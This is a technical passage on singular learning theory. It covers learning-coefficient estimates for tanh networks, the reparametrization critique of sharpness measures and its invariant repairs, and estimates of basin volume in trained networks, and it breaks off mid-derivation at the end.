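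The modes shrink quickly with degree. A theorem by Boyd, quoted in *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020), relates the rate to the distance between the real line and the nearest point in the complex plane where the function becomes infinite. For tanh this distance is π/2, so c_k² falls roughly as exp(−π√k) if the incoming weights b_j lie between −1 and 1. *Effect of Activation Functions on the Training of Overparametrized Neural Nets* (2019) proves a weaker bound with half that exponent.

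A mode has little effect on the posterior while nc_k² is well below 1, so the mode of degree k begins to matter at about exp(π√k) examples. Each mode that matters adds one squared term to the loss and can raise λ̂ by at most about 1/2.

| Examples n | Highest relevant degree | Relevant modes | Upper limit on λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 10⁶ | 19 | 10 | 5 |
| 10⁹ | 43 | 22 | 11 |
| 10²² | 259 | 130 | 65 |

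The table leaves out constant factors. For example, if the outgoing weights a_j are independent and of size about 1, the 128 neurons make each c_k² up to 128 times larger, which raises the limit at a million examples from 5 to 9.

Vaintrob took λ to be 64. By this count, λ̂ could not reach 64 before about 6 × 10²¹ examples.

The upper limit grows as (log n)². Vaintrob conjectures that λ̂ also grows this way, up to a constant factor, until it levels off at λ. With the population loss, inverse temperature plays the role of n, so Vaintrob tested the conjecture by sampling the network's weights at a range of inverse temperatures. The estimates were roughly linear in (log n)², as predicted. Vaintrob cautions that sampling at low temperatures is unreliable and that the measurement could be flawed.

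λ̂ is the rate at which the free energy's complexity penalty grows with log n. If the conjecture holds, λ̂ grows quadratically in log n, so the penalty grows cubically and is about (λ̂ log n)/3. Multiplying a measured λ̂ by log n would then overestimate the penalty by a factor of three.

### The limit was too high

Vaintrob got 64 by considering the minima where every outgoing weight is zero. The incoming weights can then take any values without changing the loss, which leaves 128 directions that affect it, and each adds 1/2 to the coefficient. Benjamin Gerraty, a doctoral student in singular learning theory, commented that this gives only an upper bound and that the true coefficient is much lower. Vaintrob agreed and added that Watanabe had sent the same correction by email.

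Aoyagi and Watanabe published the exact value in 2005. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, quotes their formula for a network with H tanh neurons, one input and one output:

λ = (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2)

where i is √H rounded down. For H = 2 it gives 2/3, the value Watanabe had calculated for the two-neuron network. For H = 128, i is 11 and λ is 260/46, or about 5.65. For large H, λ is close to √H/2, whereas Vaintrob had assumed H/2. The formula assumes uniform inputs, but normal inputs give the same λ.

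The coefficient is so low because the volume of good parameters is largest where all the incoming weights are small. If they have size n^(−t), confining the 128 weights to that range adds 128t to the coefficient. The term of degree k in the power series of tanh is then multiplied by n^(−tk), so it constrains the outgoing weights less and adds only 1/2 − tk, or nothing if that is negative. The total is lowest at t = 1/46, where the incoming weights contribute 2.78 and the terms of degree 1 to 21 contribute 2.87, giving 5.65.

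### What survives the correction

Reaching 5.65 takes at least 12 modes. The last has degree 23 and starts to matter at about 3.5 million examples, though it could matter at as few as 27,000 if the outgoing weights have size 1. The mode count therefore no longer rules out this network reaching the limit.

These figures are the earliest points at which λ̂ could level off, and it may do so much later. Vaintrob describes the data needed to see the limit as larger than the visible universe. We can read that as 10⁸⁰ examples, roughly the number of atoms in the visible universe. If λ̂ is proportional to (log n)², lowering the limit from 64 to 5.65 divides the required log n by 3.4, which still leaves about 10²⁴ examples. The estimates thus range from tens of thousands of examples to far more than any dataset contains, and only measuring λ̂ until it levels off would determine where the plateau begins.

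The calculation of λ suggests that convergence is slow. It assumes that the incoming weights are much smaller than 1, but at t = 1/46 their typical size is still 0.74 at a million examples, if we again ignore constant factors. Halving that size takes 2⁴⁶, or about 70 trillion, times as much data. These figures don't determine how close λ̂ is to 5.65 at a given n, because λ̂ could approach its limit before the weights become small.

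Vaintrob's conclusion holds up better for wider networks. With 10,000 neurons, λ is 50, which requires at least 100 modes. The last of these has degree 199 and starts to matter only at about 2 × 10¹⁵ examples, even allowing for outgoing weights of size 1. In the comments, Vaintrob maintained that the error does not affect the fundamental issue, and mentioned having written a note with a lower bound on λ of the same order as Watanabe's upper bound. The note does not seem to have appeared yet.

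The figure of 64 is also exactly the local coefficient at a minimum w* where all the outgoing weights are zero and the incoming weights are random. Near w* the 128 neurons compute linearly independent functions, so the loss curves upward in all 128 outgoing weights, which gives the value of 64. The learning coefficient of the whole model is 5.65 because other minima are far more degenerate. Vaintrob's original argument works without correction for an LLC measured at w*. The theoretical value is 64, λ̂ at a million examples is at most 5 to 9, and the two cannot agree before about 10¹⁹ examples.

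Watanabe uses the same two numbers to argue that singularities matter even in wide networks, against the common view that their effects vanish as width grows. If we freeze the incoming weights at random values and train only the outgoing ones, the model is regular with λ = H/2, which is 64 for 128 neurons. Training both layers doubles the number of trained parameters but lowers λ to 5.65. For a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and 10,000 hidden neurons, λ is 500,000 with frozen incoming weights and at most 13,737 when both layers are trained.

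Watanabe's theorem takes n to infinity at a fixed width, so it doesn't give the amount of data needed to see this difference. With one input and 128 neurons, the frozen network would also need at least 10¹⁹ examples for its measured coefficient to reach 64, by the same count of modes.

### How far the example generalizes

Vaintrob expects the gap between the limit and practice to widen in more realistic settings. Counting modes doesn't support this for networks with many inputs. With one input there is one mode per odd degree, but with 100 inputs there are 100 modes of degree 1 and 171,700 of degree 3. The degree-3 modes alone far outnumber those that a network with 10,000 hidden neurons and one output could use, so the count puts almost no limit on λ̂.

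The activation function also affects how the amount of data needed to reach the limit grows with width. Gerraty points out that in a linear network with one hidden layer, λ doesn't depend on the width once the layer is wide enough. The amount of data needed therefore need not grow with the width. For example, with one input, one output and a true function of zero, the loss is proportional to (Σ a_j b_j)², which has a single mode and a coefficient of 1/2 at any width. Gerraty says something similar holds for some ReLU networks. Without biases, a ReLU network with one input can only produce two straight lines that meet at zero, so it has two modes however many neurons there are.

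Vaintrob accepts the point about linear networks and attributes the slow convergence to activations like tanh, whose power series has terms of arbitrarily high degree. As exceptions to its critique, the post accepts that singularities can explain λ̂ in highly symmetric tasks on linear or shallow quadratic networks, and in models with around 20 parameters. The 18-parameter toy model of superposition is about that size.

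### Effective losses in language models

In language models, some patterns in the data are also too weak to affect λ̂. Zhongtian Chen and Daniel Murfet study these patterns in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*. They take a matrix of the probabilities that one string of tokens (words or parts of words) follows another, and use a singular value decomposition to write it as a sum of patterns, called modes, ordered by strength. In a large collection of English text, one strong mode predicts "to" after phrases such as "in order" and "in response".

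The effective loss is the average loss over the simplified distribution left after dropping the weaker modes. Chen and Murfet prove that λ̂ is nearly the same for the effective loss and the full loss if the dropped modes have little effect on the average loss and its gradient throughout the region the sampler explores. A measured λ̂ then describes the effective loss, and we can't use it to determine whether the full loss has the same geometry.

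This could explain why the estimator gives sensible results for language models, whose weights are almost certainly not at a minimum of the population loss. The weights might still be at a minimum of an effective loss that includes only the patterns learned so far. Chen and Murfet find this more plausible but say that their result doesn't completely resolve the question.

The theorem also holds only if nβM is smaller than γ, where M is an upper limit on the curvature of the loss in the sampled region and γ is the strength of the pull toward w*. In experiments on the language model Pythia-6.9B, nβ was 10 and γ was 300, so M would have to be below 30. Chen and Murfet found no curvature measurements for large transformers, but they cite a much smaller image classifier whose largest Hessian eigenvalue was about 150.

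The theorem covers only samplers that the pull confines more tightly than the loss does in every direction. On a quadratic loss, this means that nβh_i is less than γ for every i. Each direction of such a loss adds half of nβh_i/(nβh_i + γ) to λ̂, and this fraction is then below 1/2, so λ̂ is less than half of the theoretical coefficient.

Chen and Murfet describe the inverse temperature as a dial that sets the resolution. Suppose a pattern affects one prediction in 100,000, and removing it from the network raises the loss on that prediction by 5. The average loss then rises by 0.00005. At nβ = 30, this changes the exponent in the sampling distribution by only 0.0015, so the sampler can move freely among settings of the weights that lack the pattern. At nβ = 100,000, the change is 5, so the sampler mostly avoids those settings, and the weights that store the pattern contribute to λ̂.

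When a commenter asked whether this paper already covered the finite-data problem, Vaintrob replied that it deals with a separate issue, because it simplifies the data and then studies the geometry of the resulting loss. In the tanh example, the data are as simple as possible, and the small modes come from the network.

### Exact singularity, practical influence and usefulness

Much of the disagreement comes from conflating three logically independent claims: that trained networks are exactly singular, that singularities determine λ̂ at practical amounts of data, and that λ̂ is informative.

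The symmetries of neural networks make them formally singular, but Vaintrob doubts that the minima of a real population loss have any further degeneracy. An earlier post, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, argues that such degeneracy is unstable, because almost any small change to the loss removes it. For example, adding 10⁻⁶u² to the loss u⁴ makes the coefficient at zero jump from 1/4 to 1/2. Real data and finite networks always introduce such small deviations. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* promises a companion post on this question, but that post does not seem to have appeared yet.

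A singular model can predict λ̂ even when the real loss has no exact singularity. In the example just given, the quadratic term matters only when the loss is below about 10⁻¹². Until nβ approaches 10¹², λ̂ stays close to 1/4, the value for the singular loss u⁴, even though the true coefficient is 1/2. A singular model is useful when its loss approximates the real one well at the loss levels the sampler explores.

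Vaintrob's earlier post gives two cases in which no singular loss seems to do so. One is a two-layer linear network that learns to factor a matrix whose singular values follow a power law, roughly i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5), as they often do in trained networks. A singular model has to treat all the values below some cutoff as zero, but there is no natural place for the cutoff because neighboring values are so close. With an exponent of −0.4, for example, the 100th and 101st differ by only 0.4%. The post reports that the singular model gets even the leading behavior of the free energy wrong, but it doesn't include the calculation.

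The other case is a network that learns to add numbers modulo a fixed number. A mean-field theory predicts its free energy, and experiments confirm the prediction. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews such theories, which describe a wide network by the distribution of its neurons' weights. In this network, each neuron's incoming weights behave like an independent draw from a fixed distribution, and each neuron adds the same amount to the free energy. According to Vaintrob, the resulting λ̂ depends on an integral over that distribution and is not a rational number, though a learning coefficient would have to be.

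A low λ̂ does not show that a network sits at a singularity, because good parameters can fill a sizable volume for other reasons. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) notes that with finite data the posterior is spread out even in a regular model, and that large models usually stop training well before they reach a minimum.

λ̂ is still informative. Vaintrob considers it a well-grounded measure of the volume of low-loss parameters at a given scale, but would rather call it a heat capacity, a term from physics that doesn't imply a singularity. The earlier post cites Vaintrob's research with Nina Panickssery, in which λ̂ tracked the complexity of what a network had learned about modular addition.

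If λ̂ depends on scale, a value means little without the nβ used to measure it. If λ̂ grew as the square of log(nβ), as Vaintrob conjectures for the tanh network, raising nβ from 30 to the standard 72,000 for a million examples would make it 11 times as large for the same weights. Measuring λ̂ at several values of nβ shows whether it changes with scale. A plateau over a wide range is evidence of a stable exponent at those tolerances, although the exponent could still change at smaller ones, as it does for u⁴ + 10⁻⁶u².

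## Sharpness measures and the reparametrization critique

At a fixed nβ, the estimate λ̂ is nβ times the average rise in loss when a sampler perturbs the weights. Long before anyone estimated an LLC, researchers measured such rises and called them sharpness. A minimum is sharp if small changes to the weights raise the loss a lot, and flat if they raise it little. Many researchers expect networks at flat minima to do better on new data. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that one can change the usual sharpness measures almost at will without changing what the network computes. This objection does not apply to the theoretical LLC, and Lau and colleagues count this among its advantages.

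### Four measures of sharpness

Two common measures come straight from the Hessian at w*. The largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the steepest direction, and the trace is the sum of all the curvatures. Two others move the weights by a finite amount. The worst-case rise is the largest value of

L_n(w* + δ) − L_n(w*)

over all perturbations δ no longer than a radius ρ. The average rise is the mean of the same difference when the entries of δ are independent Gaussians with standard deviation σ.

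A small perturbation of a minimum raises the loss by about ½ Σ h_i δ_i², where h_i is the i-th eigenvalue of the Hessian and δ_i is the step along the corresponding eigenvector. Among perturbations of length ρ, the loss rises most for one along the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, and the rise is about ½ρ² times that eigenvalue. If the perturbation is random, with mean zero and variance σ² in each direction, the average rise is about ½σ² times the trace of the Hessian.

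Minima with the same Hessian trace can have very different local learning coefficients. For example, a minimally singular minimum with curvature 100 in one direction and zero in all others has a trace of 100 and a coefficient of 1/2. A minimally singular minimum with curvature 1 in a hundred directions and zero in any others also has a trace of 100, but its coefficient is 50.

Lau and colleagues point out that λ̂ resembles the average rise in loss, but the two use different perturbations. The Gaussian perturbations above have the same typical size in every direction, so steep directions dominate the average. The sampler behind λ̂ moves less far in directions where the loss rises faster, so steep and shallow directions contribute about equally if the pull toward w* is weak.

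### Making a minimum as sharp as one likes

Dinh and colleagues use the rescaling symmetry of ReLU networks. They take a network with one hidden layer and no biases, and multiply its first-layer weights by a positive number α and its second-layer weights by 1/α. (This α is unrelated to MacKay's prior precision.) The network performs equally well on new data, but its Hessian changes. The rescaling divides curvatures in the first layer by α² and multiplies those in the second layer by α². With α = 0.01, a first-layer curvature of 1 becomes 10,000. The largest eigenvalue is at least as large as the curvature along any single weight, so a suitable α pushes it above any chosen number, unless the Hessian is zero. The trace rises with it.

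The linear network with loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² shows the effect in two dimensions. Its minima (a, 1/a) all compute the same function. There the gradient of the product w₁w₂ is (1/a, a), and the Hessian is twice the outer product of this vector with itself, with eigenvalues 0 and 2(a² + 1/a²).

| Measure | At (1, 1) | At (10, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest eigenvalue | 4 | 200 |
| Trace | 4 | 200 |
| Worst-case rise, ρ = 0.1 | 0.021 | 1.0 |
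| Average rise, σ = 0.1 | 0.020 | 1.0 |
| Local learning coefficient | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The worst-case rise is so large at (10, 0.1) because a step of 0.1 leads to (10, 0), where the network always outputs zero. Dinh and colleagues apply the same idea to any ReLU network with one hidden layer. They shrink the first layer until its length is at most ρ, so that the ball around the weights includes a point where the first layer is zero and the output is constant. The worst loss in the ball is therefore at least that of the best constant prediction.

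In deeper networks, reparametrization can make many directions sharp at once. It scales down every layer except the one with the fewest weights, which it scales up to compensate. If the Hessian has rank r and that layer has k weights, at least r − k eigenvalues can be made larger than any chosen value. Reparametrization can therefore also inflate a sharpness measure that excludes a few large eigenvalues.

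Dinh and colleagues also interpret Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's 1997 definition of flatness as the volume of the whole connected region around a minimum where the loss stays within ε of its minimum value. This measure fails in the opposite way, because it is infinite at every minimum where neither layer is zero. In the example, the region is a strip along the hyperbola w₁w₂ = 1. Its area between w₁ = 1 and w₁ = A is 2√ε log A, which grows without limit as A increases. The LLC avoids this problem because it is defined using only the volume inside a ball.

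Ordinary engineering choices also change sharpness. Suppose one image classifier takes pixel values from 0 to 255, and another takes the same values divided by 255 but has first-layer weights 255 times as large. Both compute the same function of the image, but the curvatures with respect to the first-layer weights are 65,025 times as large in the first classifier. Dinh and colleagues give the example of weight normalization, which writes a weight vector as s·v/|v| and trains s and v. The length of v has no effect on the function, but the curvatures with respect to v are inversely proportional to the square of that length.

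Sharpness can still be informative about networks trained by the same procedure, even though the critique shows that it is not a property of the function a network computes. In the example, gradient descent with very small steps conserves w₁² − w₂². If both weights start at 0.1, training ends at (1, 1), whereas ending at (10, 0.1) requires w₁² − w₂² to start at about 100. With larger steps, gradient descent cannot settle where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian exceeds 2 divided by the step size. At a step size of 0.1 this limit is 20, which rules out (10, 0.1) but not (1, 1). Training may therefore rarely find the rescaled copies that Dinh and colleagues construct.

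### Why the coefficient does not change

Lau and colleagues prove that the LLC stays the same under any smooth change of coordinates with a smooth inverse. Let w = g(u) be such a change near the minimum, and let J(u) be its matrix of first derivatives. The change-of-variables formula gives the volume in the original coordinates as an integral over the new ones:

V(ε) = ∫ |det J(u)| du

The integral covers the points u near the minimum whose excess loss is below ε. Because g has a smooth inverse, det J is never zero, so on a small closed neighborhood its absolute value stays between two positive constants c₁ and c₂. If Ṽ(ε) is the volume of the same region in the u coordinates, then

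c₁ Ṽ(ε) ≤ V(ε) ≤ c₂ Ṽ(ε)

If Ṽ(ε) behaves like ε^λ (log(1/ε))^(m−1), then V(ε) lies between two constant multiples of the same expression. A different exponent or power of the logarithm would make the ratio of the two volumes tend to zero or infinity, so both coordinate systems give the same λ and m.

A ball in one coordinate system is usually not a ball in the other. This doesn't affect the result, because the image of a small ball contains a smaller ball and lies inside a larger one. Once both of these balls are small enough, they have the same exponent, so the image does too.

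The argument also applies to two points in the same parameter space if a rescaling connects them, since the rescaling preserves the loss and maps a neighborhood of one point onto a neighborhood of the other. It applies to ReLU networks wherever the volume law holds, because the rescaling is linear even though the activation function is not differentiable at zero.

### Where the invariance ends

The constant c in the volume law does change, and so does V(ε) at any given tolerance. In the example, the low-loss strip near (a, 1/a) has a half-width of about √ε/√(a² + 1/a²), so a small ball around (10, 0.1) contains about a seventh as much low-loss volume as an equal ball around (1, 1). The factor can be much larger in large networks. If the first layer has 1,000 more weights than the second, rescaling with α = 2 multiplies the volume of any region by 2^1000. The critique therefore applies to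 claims about the size of a basin at a particular tolerance as much as to claims about sharpness.

The proof also fails if the change of coordinates has no smooth inverse. For example, a linear network that uses the same weight u in three successive layers computes u³x. It can represent the same functions as the one-layer model wx, with w = u³. If the true function is zero, the one-layer model has loss w² up to a constant factor, so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/2) and λ = 1/2. The three-layer network has loss u⁶ up to the same factor, so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/6) and λ = 1/6. The Jacobian 3u² is zero at the minimum, so no positive c₁ exists. If the true function is anything else, the Jacobian at the minimum is positive and both coefficients are 1/2.

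The values 1/2 and 1/6 each assume a flat prior on the model's own weight. A flat prior on w corresponds to the density 3u² on u. Under that density, the region where |u| is below ε^(1/6) has mass 2ε^(1/2), so the coefficient is again 1/2. Resolution of singularities accounts for the change of variables in the same way. In the formula (h+1)/(2k), k = 3 comes from the loss and h = 2 from the Jacobian, which gives 1/2. Omitting the Jacobian sets h = 0 and gives 1/6. Sampling u directly with the usual flat reference measure therefore estimates 1/6.

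Lau and colleagues construct a case in which the parametrization makes a complicated function look simple. Their model computes w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where w is a single weight between 0 and 1, f₁ is the identity, and f₂ is a random lookup table. The coefficient is 1/2 when f₁ is the true function and 1/16 when f₂ is. With v = w⁸ as the parameter, it would be 1/2 in both cases. Lau and colleagues consider the example contrived because the weights of a real network do more than blend two ready-made functions, but they accept that the LLC measures complexity relative to a particular model.

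Even within one parametrization, the LLC can differ between parameters that compute the same function. In Muta and Imaizumi's linear network, for example, it depends on which of the spare neuron's weights are zero. No smooth, loss-preserving change of coordinates with a smooth inverse can map a minimum to one with a different LLC.

The exact rank of the Hessian is also invariant, because a change of coordinates turns the Hessian H at a minimum into JᵀHJ, where the Jacobian J is invertible. The critique by Dinh and colleagues therefore applies to eigenvalues, traces and numerical ranks with a cutoff, but gives no reason to prefer the coefficient to the exact rank. The coefficient does account for higher-order terms that the rank misses, and it is more robust when the Jacobian vanishes. For example, substituting w = u³ turns w² into u⁶ and lowers the rank from 1 to 0, while the coefficient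 stays the same if the prior is transformed too.

Invariance alone is a weak reason to use the local learning coefficient. The parameter count is also invariant under smooth changes of coordinates with a smooth inverse, and in a regular model the coefficient is half the parameter count.

### The estimate under rescaling

The proof covers the limit λ(w*), but the estimate λ̂ comes from a sampler that works in particular coordinates. Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on small ReLU networks by rescaling two adjacent layers by α and 1/α, with α varying over eight orders of magnitude. The estimate stayed constant up to sampling error.

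Lau and colleagues did not use the standard sampler, however, because rescaling makes the loss much steeper in some directions than in others, and plain SGLD would need impractically small steps. They multiplied its steps by a preconditioner, a diagonal matrix with entries α² for one of the rescaled layers and 1/α² for the other. They set these entries by hand from the α they had applied, which effectively gave the sampler the information needed to undo the rescaling. Nobody knows the corresponding values for a trained network, and Lau and colleagues say that in practice the preconditioner would have to be learned adaptively. RMSProp-SGLD, described earlier, partly does this.

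A preconditioner alone cannot remove the effect of the Gaussian pull, (γ/2)|w − w*|², which depends on distance in the current coordinates. If rescaling multiplies a layer's weights by 10, a step in that layer must be 10 times as long to change the function by the same amount, and the pull penalizes it 100 times as much. A correctly applied preconditioner changes how quickly the sampler explores but not the distribution it samples from, which includes the pull.

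We can calculate the effect for (w₁w₂ − 1)² using the quadratic formula λ̂ = ½nβh/(nβh + γ), where h is the nonzero eigenvalue of the Hessian. Chen and Murfet's settings for Pythia-6.9B, nβ = 10 and γ = 300, would give 0.06 at (1, 1) and 0.43 at (10, 0.1), although λ is 1/2 at both points. With nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1, λ̂ is very close to 0.5 at both. The estimate is nearly invariant only when the pull is weak compared with the curvature in every direction that contributes to λ. The constant values in the rescaling experiment suggest that the pull had little influence there.

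### Sharpness measures that are invariant too

*ASAM* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2021) repairs sharpness by measuring each perturbation relative to the weight it changes. Let s_i = δ_i/|w_i|, where δ_i is the change in weight w_i. Adaptive sharpness is the largest rise in loss over all perturbations for which the vector s has length at most ρ. At (a, 1/a), relative changes s₁ and s₂ take the product of the weights from 1 to (1 + s₁)(1 + s₂), which does not depend on a. With ρ = 0.1, the adaptive sharpness is 0.021 everywhere on the hyperbola.

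A weight of zero cannot move under this rule. Kwon and colleagues add a small constant to every |w_i| for numerical stability, which lets such weights move but makes the invariance only approximate.

Petzka, Kamp and colleagues (2020), in *Relative Flatness and Generalization*, instead combine the curvature of one layer with the size of its weights. For a layer with weight rows w_s, they define relative flatness as

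κ = Σ ⟨w_s, w_t⟩ Tr(H_st)

where the sum runs over all pairs of rows, and H_st contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to rows s and t. Despite the name, a larger κ means a sharper minimum. In the example, the layer with the single weight w₁ gives a² × 2/a² = 2 at every minimum. For linear regression with squared error, κ reduces to a constant times the squared length of the weight vector, the penalty that ridge regression uses.

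Relative flatness is invariant to rescaling whole layers, but not to rescaling the individual neurons that feed the chosen layer. Petzka and colleagues remove this dependence by first dividing each of these neurons' outputs by that output's variance over the training data. Their measure still describes only one layer at a time.

Both repairs deal with rescaling, but transformer attention heads have a larger set of symmetries, and adaptive sharpness is not invariant to all of them. For example, let p and q be vectors of two weights each, with loss (p·q − 1)². Rotating both vectors by the same angle leaves the loss unchanged. At p = q = (1, 0), adaptive sharpness with ρ = 0.1 is 0.021. After a rotation by 45 degrees it is about 0.011, because all four weights can now move and the same total relative step changes the product less.

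For this reason, da Silva, Dangel and Oore (2025), in *Hide & Seek*, measure sharpness on a quotient space, where each point represents a set of weight settings connected by a symmetry. They look for the largest rise in loss within a ball on this space, following its geodesics, the counterpart of straight lines on a curved surface. Approximating the geodesics to first order recovers existing adaptive measures, but they report that their measure correlates with generalization in transformers only when it includes higher-order terms.

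In the two-weight example, the weights (w₁, w₂) affect the loss only through their product z = w₁w₂, so the quotient is a line with loss (z − 1)², whose second derivative is 2. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (Miyagawa, 2026) defines quotient flatness as the trace of the Hessian on such a space. It proves that if stochastic gradient descent with batch size B and step size η is stable near an exact fit, quotient flatness is at most 2B/η. In a test on a ReLU network with ten neurons, all 11 stable combinations of batch size and step size satisfied the bound. However, the theorem concerns an idealized algorithm that takes its steps on the quotient. Ordinary training takes steps in the weights, and whether those steps are stable depends on the value of a.

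*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) argues that flatness has no intrinsic meaning until one has removed the symmetry directions. The LLC doesn't require identifying the symmetries first, because those directions are exactly flat and add nothing to the coefficient. For example, the coefficient is 1/2 for both (w₁w₂ − 1)² and (z − 1)².

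Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, trace the problem to the metric, the rule for measuring lengths in parameter space. Calculating the eigenvalues of a Hessian H implicitly assumes a metric, usually the identity matrix, which people then forget to transform when they change coordinates. If G is the matrix of the metric, the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H at a minimum are invariant as long as G transforms along with H.

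Suppose we change coordinates to 10w₁ and w₂/10. The point (1, 1) becomes (10, 0.1), where the ordinary Hessian has an eigenvalue of 200. The metric G changes from the identity to a diagonal matrix with entries 0.01 and 100, so the eigenvalues of G⁻¹H are still 4 and 0.

This solves the problem of giving the same point new coordinates, but not the problem of symmetry. If training in the original coordinates ends at (10, 0.1), the metric there is still the identity and the eigenvalue is 200. Kristiadi and colleagues make this distinction and leave symmetry to future work.

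A metric that depends only on the network's outputs would handle both problems. The Fisher information matrix is the natural candidate, but Kristiadi and colleagues note that it has no inverse in networks with more parameters than they need. At a minimum that reproduces the truth exactly, the Fisher matrix equals the Hessian, so replacing the inverse with a pseudoinverse turns every nonzero eigenvalue into 1, and the trace becomes the rank. Adding a small multiple of the identity, τI, instead makes the matrix invertible and gives a trace of Σ h_i/(h_i + τ). This is MacKay's effective parameter count with α/n = τ, and it is invariant only if the added term is transformed too.

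Another option is the Fisher–Rao norm, the squared length of the weight vector as measured by the Fisher matrix. Computing it doesn't require inverting the matrix. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) uses this norm and relative flatness because layer-wise rescaling changes neither. But an invariant measure isn't necessarily useful. In the comparison by Petzka and colleagues, the Fisher–Rao norm was the only invariant competitor to relative flatness, and it had the weakest correlation with the generalization gap.

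The LLC requires less structure than these measures. It needs no metric, because any smooth, positive density near w* gives the same exponent. However, the exponent carries no information about scale. Multiplying the loss (z − 1)² by 100 raises the quotient flatness from 2 to 200 but leaves the coefficient at 1/2.

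## Basin volume and robustness to perturbation

We can express the volume law as a cost in bits. Suppose someone knows only that a parameter lies in a given ball around w*, and wants to narrow it down to the part where the loss is within ε of its value at w*. Each bit of information halves the remaining volume, so Lau and colleagues put the cost at

−log₂(V(ε)/V_B)

where V_B is the volume of the ball. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, halving the tolerance divides the volume by 2^λ and costs λ more bits.

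When the tolerance is small, each halving adds about 1 bit for the bowl w₁² + w₂² and about 0.25 bits for w₁²w₂⁴. Starting from the square where both parameters run from −1 to 1, reaching a tolerance of 0.0001 takes 13.6 bits for the bowl and 2.4 bits for w₁²w₂⁴. Halving the tolerance again adds 1 bit for the bowl and 0.24 bits for w₁²w₂⁴, already close to the limit of 0.25. In a network with λ = 100, each halving adds 100 bits and shrinks the volume by a factor of about 10³⁰. It takes further steps, such as rounding the weights to a grid (quantization), to turn these bits into an actual code for the weights.

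### A rate, not a volume

The coefficient λ determines the factor by which a basin's volume shrinks when the loss tolerance is halved, but the volume itself also depends on the constant c in the volume law. Two minima with the same λ can therefore have basins that differ in size by any factor. For example, if a regular model with 1,000 parameters has two minima, and the loss is four times as curved at one as at the other in every direction, λ is 500 at both, but the basin around the more curved minimum is smaller by a factor of 2^1000 at every small tolerance.

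A basin with a lower coefficient can also be the smaller one. Take two basins with volumes

V₁ = 0.001 ε^(1/4) and V₂ = ε^(1/2)

At ε = 10⁻⁴, V₁ is 0.0001 and V₂ is 0.01, so the basin with the lower coefficient has a hundredth of the other's volume. The volumes are equal at ε = 10⁻¹², and V₁ is larger only below that. Since the posterior concentrates on parameters within about 1/n of the minimum loss, a Bayesian learner would need roughly a trillion examples before its posterior put more weight on the first basin.

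### Estimating the volume itself

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, tried to measure volume directly, as the probability that weights drawn from a trained network's initialization distribution produce a network that behaves like it. Two networks count as behaving alike if the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between their predictions is below a cutoff, usually 0.01 nats. This divergence is zero at the trained weights, so they are always a minimum of the divergence, even if training stopped early.

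The method builds on one that W. Ronny Huang and colleagues published in 2020. It picks a random direction from the trained weights and searches for the distance at which the divergence reaches the cutoff. With d weights and a uniform measure, the volume is that of a unit ball times the average of the distance's d-th power. This counts only points that a straight line from the trained weights reaches without crossing the cutoff. Scherlis and Belrose weight the points along each line by the Gaussian density of the initial weights. Otherwise the volume could be infinite, because some weights, such as those attached to pixels that are blank in every test image, have no effect.

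The average is correct in principle, but a few extremely rare directions account for most of it. Suppose an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions has half-widths of 1 in half of them and 10 in the rest. A typical random direction reaches the surface at a distance of about 1.4, whereas a ball with the same volume has a radius of about 3.2. Volume scales as the 1,000th power of the radius, so the typical estimate is too small by about 350 orders of magnitude, and a few hundred more samples would hardly help. A large overestimate is very unlikely, since the chance of exceeding the true volume by a factor of k is at most 1/k. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds and trust the larger of two estimates.

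To raise the bound, they sampled flat directions more often and corrected for the uneven sampling. The running averages of squared gradients kept by the Adam optimizer worked well for identifying flat directions. Surprisingly, using the full Hessian hardly improved on uniform sampling.

They applied the method to a digit classifier with 4,810 parameters, an image classifier with 3.4 million, and Pythia-31M, a small language model. For Pythia-31M the estimated probability was 1 in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸), or about 39 bits per parameter. The estimate is this low partly because a Gaussian gives less probability to regions far from its center. Training that moves the weights outward therefore lowers the estimate even if the basin stays the same size.

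The estimated volume of Pythia-31M dropped rapidly at the start of training and then fell smoothly. Scherlis and Belrose also trained a "poisoned" image classifier to do well on the training data and badly on a separate set of images. Its volume was larger than the normal classifier's for much of training, but smaller by the end.

### Why the slope disagrees with λ̂

The slope of a log-log plot of such a volume against the cutoff should be comparable to a local learning coefficient. For Pythia-31M the slope was about d/2, or some 15 million, the value for a regular model. The image classifier gave a similar result for cutoffs between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻². Estimates of λ̂ for neural networks, however, are below d/2. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the KL divergence may be less degenerate than the training loss, or that the Gaussian cuts off the flat directions.

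The sampling method may also produce this slope by itself. Suppose only 100 of 1,000 directions affect the divergence, which rises quadratically in each of them, so that the true exponent is 50. A random direction nearly always has about a tenth of its squared length in those 100 directions, so the divergence rises quadratically along it too, and the distance to the cutoff is proportional to the square root of the cutoff. The volume estimate raises that distance to the power 1,000, which gives an exponent of 500. Detecting the lower value would require a direction that avoids nearly all the curvature, and no feasible sample would contain one. The measured slope is therefore weak evidence that these networks are close to regular.

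Scherlis and Belrose mention a slower alternative that uses the same sampler as λ̂. Let F(β) again be minus the logarithm of the integral that normalizes the sampling distribution. The derivative of F(β) − nβL_n(w*) with respect to β is n[E L_n(w) − L_n(w*)], which equals λ̂/β. Hence the change in this quantity between two inverse temperatures is

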